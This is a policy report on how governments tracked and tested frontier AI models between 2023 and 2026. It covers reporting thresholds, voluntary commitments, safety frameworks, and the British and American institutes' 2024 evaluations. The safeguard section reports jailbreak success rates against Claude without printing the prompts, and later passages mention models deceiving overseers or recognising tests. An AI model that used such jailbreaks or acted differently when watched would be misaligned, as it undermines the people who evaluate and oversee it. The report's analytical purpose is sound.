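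The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards still met the definition, since a user might remove them.

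Companies had to report three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were protecting them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer

Nobody can tell from a definition like this whether a model will be dangerous before it is trained. The order therefore set a temporary threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, which a company can estimate in advance. A model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single calculations such as multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

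Anyone who acquired, built or owned a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, and one that managed 40 percent would need about 29 days. The government could therefore learn who could train a reportable model within a month, even if they had not announced plans to do so.

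Computing power is a rough guide to danger. A company might train a dangerous model using less than the threshold, and a model above it might be harmless. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace the numbers with better technical conditions and keep them up to date.

The reporting duty covered the results of tests that a company had run but did not require it to run any, so a developer that skipped a test for bioweapons risk had nothing to report about that risk. Like other reporting duties, it gave officials no way to stop a release, but it did apply to companies that had signed no pledge. Developers mainly had to send in records they already had, so the duty could fairly be called bureaucratic only if officials made no use of those records.

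Other parts of the order brought slower benefits by building expertise. Biden told NIST to write guidance on red-teaming, and told the Department of Energy to develop tools for testing whether models could assist with nuclear, biological and chemical threats. In July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every task due within 270 days. But presidents can revoke their predecessors' orders, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025, although nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments.

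China had gone further in one respect, because its rules from August 2023 required providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). These rules mainly concern content and discrimination, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values", and deal much less with catastrophes.

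### The Bletchley summit

Two days after Biden signed the order, about 150 people gathered for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. They also supported a scientific report on those risks, which Yoshua Bengio led and which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

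A smaller group, which did not include China, discussed testing on the second day. It consisted of ten countries, the European Union and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

The companies' commitments are difficult to establish. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that countries and companies accepted "state-led testing" of the next models before their release. The statement from the session itself, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much more cautious. It says that participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and that governments acknowledged an increasing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models before and after release. No company promised to hand over a specific model by a specific date with a specific level of access. Axios' *Global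 leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that it wasn't clear which models governments would test, or when.

Several participants suggested that governments would eventually have to put the voluntary commitments into law. Another suggestion was to presume a model dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, perhaps once it passes some threshold of ability. Civil society groups at the summit called for regulation of harms that were already well established. Executives of medium-sized technology companies complained to Axios that they couldn't take part because invitations had gone only to companies with the largest models.

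Participants also welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 group of large democracies had just published under Japan's presidency. They expected it to be a baseline for frontier AI companies.

### The British and American institutes

Britain already had a testing team by the time of the summit. The government had announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding, and on 2 November it turned the taskforce's research team into the AI Safety Institute. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the taskforce, stayed on as chair of the institute. The taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with the science ministry.

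The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, carry out safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its first evaluations would cover misuse, the strength of safeguards, loss of control, and effects on society such as manipulation and biased advice.

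Ministers gave two main reasons for a government to do this work. Most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also required secret knowledge. Testers can't tell whether a model's instructions for a weapon are correct unless they know the correct instructions, which governments are reluctant to share with companies.

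The British government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the AI Safety Institute could show that it still needed the money. The institute also received priority use of a £300 million network of supercomputers. By early 2024 it had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations.

The AI Safety Institute had no legal power to access models. Leading companies had pledged earlier in 2023 to give the taskforce "priority access" to their systems, and the government could only say that it would seek the same for the institute. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several other companies welcomed the institute in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Their statements supported cooperation in general but gave no details about access.

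The US Department of Commerce (2023) announced an American institute during the same summit. It placed the institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop standards for testing models and identifying AI-made content, and to provide places where researchers could run tests. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer. The institute was to help the department carry out its duties under Biden's order, but the Secretary of Commerce held the power to demand reports. Like its British counterpart, the institute needed a company's consent to test an unreleased model.

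The American institute's finances were much weaker. According to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a policy memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, NIST had $10 million to establish the institute in the 2024 fiscal year, while the agency's overall budget fell by more than 10 percent. Taylor (2024), in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, reported that NIST had frozen hiring and cut its numbers of students and postdoctoral researchers. The British taskforce's initial funding was roughly twelve times the American institute's first budget at the exchange rate of the time, although the British money had to pay for more than testing. With so little money, the American institute was more likely to test too few models than to burden companies with too much paperwork.

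The institute was also easier to abolish, because it was established within NIST on a temporary basis, as Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* describes. Even so, in May 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategy for it and announced plans for a global network of similar bodies, which would meet near San Francisco, where the institute had recently opened an office.

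### The Seoul commitments

Raimondo's announcement coincided with the second AI summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including nine that had already signed the White House pledges. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu.ai.

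The signatories repeated all eight White House commitments in shortened form, then addressed the biggest gap in them, which was what a company should do after a bad test result. In the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It also had to explain how the company would reduce risks and what it would do when a model reached a threshold.

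In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The promise not to develop matters because a dangerous model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals the weights. The White House pledges included nothing similar.

The commitments leave most of the judgement to the companies. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. The commitments make these decisions easier to scrutinise by requiring that it be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The provision on outside involvement is weak. Companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders are involved.

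### How a safety framework works

Some leading developers had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December.

Under OpenAI's version, the company would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It would rate the model both without and with safeguards, and the worst rating in any area would determine what happened next.

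| Worst rating with safeguards | Can OpenAI release the model? | Can OpenAI develop it further? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Yes | Yes |
| High | No | Yes |
| Critical | No | No |

Suppose OpenAI had built Heron, the imaginary model that can break into a well-defended network without expert help. Under the framework, a model counted as a high cybersecurity risk if it could carry out such an attack from start to finish once given a detailed strategy. If Heron reached that level without safeguards, OpenAI would first have to tighten security around the weights, because anyone who stole them could remove any safeguards OpenAI added later.

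Staff would then train Heron to refuse requests for attacks, add filters, and test it again. If the rating fell to medium, OpenAI could release the model. If it stayed high, OpenAI could keep developing Heron but not release it. A model that could devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal would be rated critical, and OpenAI would have to stop developing it unless safeguards brought the rating down.

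To catch problems early, OpenAI planned to repeat the tests during training whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. This measure includes improvements in training methods as well as extra hardware. An internal advisory group would review the results and make recommendations, company leaders would decide, and the board could reverse their decision.

The main benefit of a rule like this is that a company chooses its response before it has spent heavily on a particular model and told customers when to expect it. Employees and outsiders can also compare what the company does with what it said it would do, which they could not do when a company promised only to test.

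But if Heron's testers missed the break-in and recorded a medium risk, OpenAI could follow its framework and still release a dangerous model. The people interpreting phrases such as "hardened targets" also worked for a company that wanted to sell the model.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Bengio welcomed the Seoul promise to halt dangerous models. The complaint about the White House pledges also applied to the Seoul commitments, since OpenAI and Anthropic were promising to publish a kind of policy they already had. The promise to publish was more substantial for companies that had never published thresholds.

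More companies soon made similar promises. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed separate commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, pledging to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025 along with Nvidia and Magic AI (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to twenty.

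## How governments tested models before release in 2024

By May 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, but AI companies were slow to give them unreleased models. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised this access before the Bletchley summit. Six months later the Ada Lovelace Institute cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide it for their latest models. That month the safety institute's *Fourth progress report* announced its first published test results, which came from models that were already public.

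### Getting hold of the models

Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, reported in February that the companies wanted the British testers to work faster and to explain how long the tests would take and what would happen if they found a fault. These were fair questions, although what happened after a fault was found depended largely on the companies themselves.

Access improved in June, when Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institute passed its results to its American counterpart, with which it had signed a partnership in April, according to MeriTalk. A post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on the Effective Altruism Forum called this better than nothing. It inferred that the testers had very shallow access, partly because Anthropic seemed not to have shared its techniques for getting the model to answer requests it would normally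 refuse. Users with more time might later bring out dangerous abilities that the testers had missed.

On 29 August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their release. They would also research ways to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

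*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period, no required depth of access and no power to delay a launch. A company could therefore ignore the institute's suggestions and release a model regardless of what the testers found. The US center renegotiated both agreements in 2026.

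The companies may have had the same motive as the chemical manufacturers who joined Responsible Care. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a growing push, including in California, to regulate catastrophic AI risks. But signing gave the government an agreed way to access models before their public release, which it had previously lacked.

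### Which risks and which tasks

The American and British institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) soon used this route twice. They tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering. Both models are long out of date, so their scores don't show what current models can do, but the two technical reports describe in unusual detail how a government evaluation works.

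The US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report on Claude covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes included software development partly because a model that cannot hack might still help someone build a specialised model that can. Their report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered the same areas except safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared methods with the other.

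| Area | American tests | British tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection | Results not published |
| Cyberattacks | 40 challenges from Cybench, a public collection | 47 challenges, of which 32 were private |
| Software and AI development | 9 tasks from MLAgentBench, a public collection | 14 groups of tasks, including general reasoning |
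| Safeguards (Claude only) | Harmful requests with four methods of attack | Harmful requests and agent tasks with four methods of attack |

The biology questions were about practical laboratory work, such as finding the fault in a procedure or planning how to join pieces of DNA. Models already did about as well as experts on textbook questions, so testers would have learned little from a slightly higher score on those. LAB-Bench also included scores from human experts with PhD-level training. The published tests covered skills that a weapons maker would share with an ordinary researcher, and none directly measured knowledge of biological weapons.

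In most of the cyber tests, the model had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden flag. Cybench takes its challenges from professional-level competitions. The first human team to solve the easiest challenge took two minutes, and the first to solve the hardest took almost 25 hours. Public challenges like these let testers compare a model with human teams, but the model may have seen the answers in its training data, so the British institute also had experts write private ones.

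British experts also rated the difficulty of each challenge. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. Most of the tasks were at these two levels, and none required the skills of a government hacking team. In the Claude test, none were designed to measure knowledge of critical infrastructure or social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). A good result could not rule out danger in the areas the tasks omitted.

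The testers ran the same tasks on models that were already public. They compared Claude with its own June version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early version of o1). Such comparisons help estimate how much danger a release would add. If a new model is no better at hacking than one that criminals have been able to use for months, releasing it probably changes little. This reasoning is weaker when testers apply it to every release in turn, because small improvements can add up to a large one.

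### How the models took the tests

A model by itself only produces text. To let it act, the testers built an agent, which is software that connects a model to tools and lets it take many steps towards a goal. In a hacking challenge, an attempt went like this:

1. The software sent the model a description of the task, a list of its tools and a record of everything it had done so far.
2. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed a command, such as a scan of the target computer.
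3. The software ran the command inside an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the record.
4. The cycle repeated until the model submitted the flag or reached its limit, which was 100 messages on Cybench.

The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter for running short programs, and Ghidra, a US National Security Agency program that helps analysts work out what a piece of software does.

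Elicitation began with a trial run on a separate set of practice tasks. Staff read the records of each attempt, looked for problems that had held the model back, and adjusted the instructions and tools before running the full tests. Such changes can affect a score considerably. Claude did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had a Python interpreter and some biology software, but significantly worse than the experts without those tools. The tools made no clear difference on questions about joining DNA.

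Criminals can also work with a model, so the British testers tried helping Claude with three hacking challenges of at least apprentice level. In one, Claude consistently found two of three flaws but could not complete the central part of the attack, even with extra hints. In another, the testers gave it the correct strategy and part of the code, and it still failed to write a working attack. These failures are more informative than a score of zero on an automated test because they show that Claude needed much more than a little help.

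The agents probably suited Claude better than its competitors because the testers had tuned them mainly for the two Claude models. This made the testers less likely to underestimate the new Claude model, but it also made comparisons with OpenAI's models less fair. o1 was harder to test because the early version OpenAI provided often made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its answers. The testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but some problems remained after the first full run, so they fixed those and ran everything again.

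### How the testers scored them

The institutes reported two scores on hacking challenges. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and Pass@10 is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. Pass@10 is often more relevant because an attacker can keep trying. On Cybench, Claude's Pass@1 was 26.5 percent and its Pass@10 was 32.5 percent.

In MLAgentBench, an agent must improve an existing AI program, such as one that identifies sea animals in underwater photographs. The unimproved program scores 0 percent, and the best known human result usually counts as 100 percent. In biology, the testers adjusted the human scores because the experts had been free to skip questions, while the models had to answer every one. For each skipped question, the testers gave the experts the credit that a random guess would have earned.

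The main results outside biology were as follows. "Best rival" means the highest-scoring comparison model on that test.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best rival in that test | o1 | Best rival in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British non-expert hacking tasks, ten attempts | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| British apprentice hacking tasks, ten attempts | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
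| MLAgentBench, average score | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| British software engineering, one attempt | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| British general reasoning, one attempt | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither Claude nor o1 was a dramatic advance on competing models. In biology, Claude was about as good as the experts at reading tables and clearly worse at three of the five kinds of question. The testers found o1 weaker than the experts at four of the five, but it matched the experts on questions about joining DNA when the testers asked each question 20 times and took its most common answer. Most models did worse when the testers turned some of the multiple-choice questions into open ones, which suggests that the models had been getting some answers by elimination. Some of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 where the correct length was 379.

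The same report gives o1's result on apprentice tasks as 46 percent in its summary and 36 percent in its detailed results. The discrepancy is probably a mistake, but it affects whether o1 matched or trailed its best rival.

A more serious problem is that scores can differ so much between two rounds of testing that comparing them is risky, even when the test has the same name. The upgraded Claude was tested again as a comparison model in the o1 test. Within about a month, its score on apprentice tasks rose from 36 to 46 percent, and its MLAgentBench score fell from 57 to 49 percent. Between the two reports, the testers had changed the number of attempts and the limits on each one. On a single MLAgentBench task, making a language model run faster, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 47 percent in the first report and 3 percent in the second.

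In October and November 2024, the institutes joined Singapore's institute in a practice exercise to learn how to run a joint evaluation. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had already released. NIST acknowledged that some of the tests were probably too easy for the model.

### Whether o1 was better at hacking

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the next-best models solved 14, a gap of 10 percentage points. However, 40 challenges are a small sample of those the testers could have chosen, and with a different 40 the gap might have been larger, smaller or reversed.

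The standard error measures roughly how much a score would vary between samples. If a model solves a share p of N tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/N). o1 solved 45% of 40 tasks, so its standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/40), or 7.9 percentage points. A rival model solved 35%, so its standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65/40), or 7.5 points. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(7.9² + 7.5²), or about 11 points.

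The 10-point gap between the models is smaller than its standard error. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly −11 to +31 points, so the test does not show that either model performs better. With the same success rates, the testers would have needed about 190 tasks for the gap to be twice its standard error.

This calculation ignores some useful information, because both models attempted the same challenges. Some challenges are easy for every model and others are too hard for all of them, and a task-by-task comparison removes that variation. The o1 model solved every challenge that any comparison model solved. Set against a rival that solved 14, the results were:

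| | Rival solved it | Rival failed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 solved it | 14 | 4 |
| o1 failed | 0 | 22 |

The difference between the models is therefore 1 on four tasks and 0 on the other 36. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the standard error of the gap is 0.3/√40, or about 5 points. The gap is now about twice its standard error, which would usually count as reasonable evidence that o1 was better.

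Even so, the comparison depends on four tasks, too few for the usual rule of two standard errors to be reliable. If the models were equally good, and each was equally likely to win each of those tasks, the same model would win all four one time in eight. The comparison favours o1 but is not conclusive.

On a cryptography challenge called Permuted, o1 succeeded in all ten attempts and no comparison model succeeded once, so o1 was almost certainly better at that challenge. It is uncertain whether o1 was better at hacking in general, especially since three of the challenges that only o1 solved were in cryptography.

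### Attacks on Claude's safeguards

The safeguard tests relied on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's protections. The British institute reused, unchanged, an attack it had developed against the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test the new version. On harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection, the new version complied with 78 percent on the first try and 98 percent within five tries.

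A jailbreak can also make a model less competent, which makes its compliance less dangerous. The testers checked for this by applying the attack to harmless graduate-level science questions, and Claude's accuracy fell only from 60.6 to 60.1 percent. Another attack raised an agent's compliance with harmful multi-step tasks from 13 to 84 percent. However, the new model resisted one attack better than its predecessor, complying with 19 percent of requests within 20 tries, compared with 53 percent for the older model.

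The American institute measured how useful the answers were by having a language model grade each one from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). An ordinary model might refuse to read such material, so the testers used a non-public "helpful only" version of the new Claude as the grader. They compared its scores with those staff had given 50 answers by hand. The scores matched exactly on 32 answers and were within one point on 47. Without an attack, 98 percent of Claude's answers scored 1, but under each of the four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

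The British institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and noted that other public models had the same weakness. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* called the findings on biology and safeguards alarming. The alarm about safeguards seems justified, since known attacks worked on most requests. The biology results are weaker evidence of danger, because Claude narrowly beat the experts on one kind of multiple-choice question and nobody had tested whether it could help a person do real laboratory work.

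Weak safeguards also matter less in a model that can't do much harm. In 2024 Anthropic could reasonably argue that the upgraded Claude was not yet dangerous enough for a jailbreak to be a disaster, but that argument gets weaker as models become more capable. A company can also use protections outside the model, such as closing the accounts of people who misuse it, and the testers didn't assess these.

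### What the companies and the public learned

Both companies received the testers' initial findings before they released their models. The public report on Claude appeared on 19 November, four weeks after the release, and UK AISI publicly announced the results for o1 on 18 December, 13 days after the release. Anthropic had already told customers in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* that the two institutes had tested the new Claude.

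The institutes left out the details of their jailbreaks, and the British institute kept all its biology findings private. Neither report describes any change that a company made in response to the tests, so outsiders could not tell whether the testing had made either model safer.

These two cases therefore support the charge that testing was ineffective more than the charge that it was bureaucratic. Neither report mentions a delayed launch, and the institutes spent far less on the tests than it would have cost to have people do the same tasks. The tests did give governments technical knowledge and practice, which were among the reasons for creating the institutes, but that benefit is different from making a particular release safer.

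### What the testers lacked

The testers identified many of the tests' limits themselves. They had a "limited period of access" to each model and expected users to find better techniques after release. Because time was short, staff in the British software tests on Claude did not run some tasks the intended number of times and might have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model. The British institute also wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability.

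The government testers also couldn't be sure they had tested the model the public would use. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections planned for release and had trouble using tools. On a set of British tasks with deliberately faulty tools, it succeeded in 24 percent of attempts, while the older o1-preview succeeded in 73 percent. The report doesn't explain the difference, but the early version's trouble with tools is a likely cause. If so, OpenAI's finished model may have been considerably more capable than the one the governments tested.

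The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in May about a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version of a model and companies put a different one into their products. This can happen without dishonesty, because companies keep improving a model until shortly before launch, and testers who want several weeks with it will usually get an unfinished version. A sensible compromise would be to test an early version thoroughly and then repeat the most important tests on the final one.

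Elicitation was also weak, because the testers used fairly simple agents and did not have time to try many designs. On Cybench, letting Claude send 100 messages instead of 50 raised its success rate by less than one percentage point, so a higher limit would probably have changed little for Claude. But o1 was still solving new challenges when the other models had mostly stopped, which suggests that the limit led testers to underestimate its ability. UK AISI reported in 2026 that giving agents more computing power changes both their measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. Neither 2024 report discusses whether a model might recognise a test and behave differently, which became a greater concern with later models.

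Later research by Charnock and colleagues suggests that it would have helped to base testers' level of access on the model and on how the results would be used. They say black-box access may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. They recommend grey-box access and substantial information about the model after a big jump in ability, and white-box access when a release decision depends on the result.

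By this standard, the 2024 arrangements were probably adequate for an upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They seem weak for o1, one of the first models of a new type, even though the public already had o1-preview. The testers mostly worked from the models' answers. Internal data such as log-probabilities, the model's numerical estimates of how likely each piece of text is to come next, can make measurements less noisy. Knowing what tests the company has run and how its protections work helps outsiders find what it has overlooked.

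Companies have reasons to limit this access. Testers could leak trade secrets or information about how to defeat a model's protections, and a longer evaluation takes up staff time and may interfere with a launch. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly deal with these risks by using methods from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and a single member of staff to coordinate with the testers. Giving testers more time could also benefit the company, because testers who can repeat an experiment are less likely to report a danger that isn't there.

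Even with better access, the institutes would have had no authority over a release. In both reports, they repeated the British institute's earlier warning that its tests did not certify a model as safe. The rule that applied to o1 came from OpenAI's own safety framework, and OpenAI (2024) restated it in the document it published with the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to be able to block dangerous models, as medicines regulators can, and argued that testing is meaningless without that power.

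Testing could be useful even if a government had no power to block a release, since a company might fix a problem that testers showed it, and the government could use the results to prepare its own defences. But that power would have ensured that testers got access to the models. In 2026, Anthropic could still release a model called Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

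## Changes of government and the case against the programmes, 2024 to 2025

Labour won Britain's general election in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the most powerful AI models. Six months later Donald Trump returned to the White House and revoked Biden's binding rules. Both governments renamed their testing institutes in 2025 and told them to concentrate on national security. The institutes kept testing models. In December 2026 Britain still had no law of the kind Labour had promised.

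### Labour's missing bill

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. Ministers were vaguer two weeks after the election in the King's Speech, which lists a government's plans for new laws. They said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (quoted in Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*).

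In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not include it (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026). Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. Rough found that ministers had not used this power by October.

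Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Within a week, he had spread responsibility for technology policy across government, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). He abolished the technology department, and ministers admitted in September that parts of it had yet to be reassigned, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office.

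Parliamentary committees have pressed for a law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted an oversight body "with teeth", according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model or halt its release. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

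Ministers have sent mixed signals. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "We will legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The document proposed considering AI measures under a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Days later the government proposed a new clause for that bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, says the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. On that reading, the clause comes closer to Labour's original promise than anything the party had proposed in office.

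By the end of November, though, Burnham was emphasising an international agreement. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluations. Ministers wanted common international safeguards before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

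The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further on 6 December and rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the argument that Britain might pass such a law and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

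Reynolds has a point about bargaining power, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Nobody has made companies choose between accepting a test and giving up British customers, so it is unclear who is right. Voluntary access has become an argument against legislation, although in 2023 several participants at the Bletchley summit expected voluntary commitments to lead to laws.

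### From safety to security in Britain

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the British institute on 14 February 2025. The table draws on the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* and on *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), the fuller explanation he gave Parliament ten days later.

| | What changed | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Safety" became "Security" | The initials AISI |
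| Mandate | More emphasis on national security and crime | Testing advanced models and advising the government, without regulatory powers |
| Staff | A new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office | Ian Hogarth as chair, and the existing research team |
| Subjects dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | Work on bias elsewhere in Kyle's department |
| Subjects kept | More work on fraud and child sexual abuse images | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and risks from the models themselves |
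| Access agreements | A separate agreement with Anthropic on public services and economic growth | Voluntary access to models |
| Publications | A narrower range of subjects | Published research and test results |

Kyle said that the work "won't change", and told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. He was wrong about the original plans, since the government had said in 2023 that the institute's first evaluations would cover biased advice. He was mostly right about the tests. The two reports the institute published with the Americans in late 2024 contained no tests of bias, so in practice Kyle removed a subject that had played little part in its best-known tests.

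Some press coverage exaggerated the change. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* concluded that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" along with bias and free speech. But Kyle told Parliament that dangers might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with both.

AI Now (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. It warned that using frontier models for defence could endanger national security because the models have inherent cyber vulnerabilities. A body that tests models for danger while its partners want to use them may also come under pressure to find them good enough. That worry is reasonable, though the partnership alone doesn't show that there has been any such pressure.

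### Trump's revocation and the new American center

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered officials to review what agencies had done under it and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. The Commerce Department had not finished the permanent reporting rule it proposed in September 2024, so companies no longer had to tell the federal government about their largest training runs.

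The American institute survived, though for some months this looked doubtful. Vice President JD Vance attacked the emphasis on safety at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and TechCrunch took the speech as a hint that the administration would dismantle the institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the same month. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the new mandate.

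| | What changed | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI | Its place within NIST |
| Mandate | Helping American companies, comparing them with foreign rivals and opposing "burdensome" foreign rules | Testing models and developing voluntary standards |
| Staff | Kelly left as director | A technical team that continued to run evaluations |
| Subjects dropped | No mention of bias, discrimination or the labelling of AI-made content | None of these in the new mandate |
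| Subjects kept | New work on hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Access agreements | New terms for OpenAI and Anthropic by May 2026 | The agreements themselves, still voluntary |
| Publications | Comparisons of Chinese and American models | Evaluation reports and technical guidance |

The administration changed what it meant by bias. In the July 2023 fact sheet that AGORA reproduces, companies promised research on avoiding "harmful bias and discrimination". In March 2025 Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had dropped AI safety and fairness from its instructions to outside research partners and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

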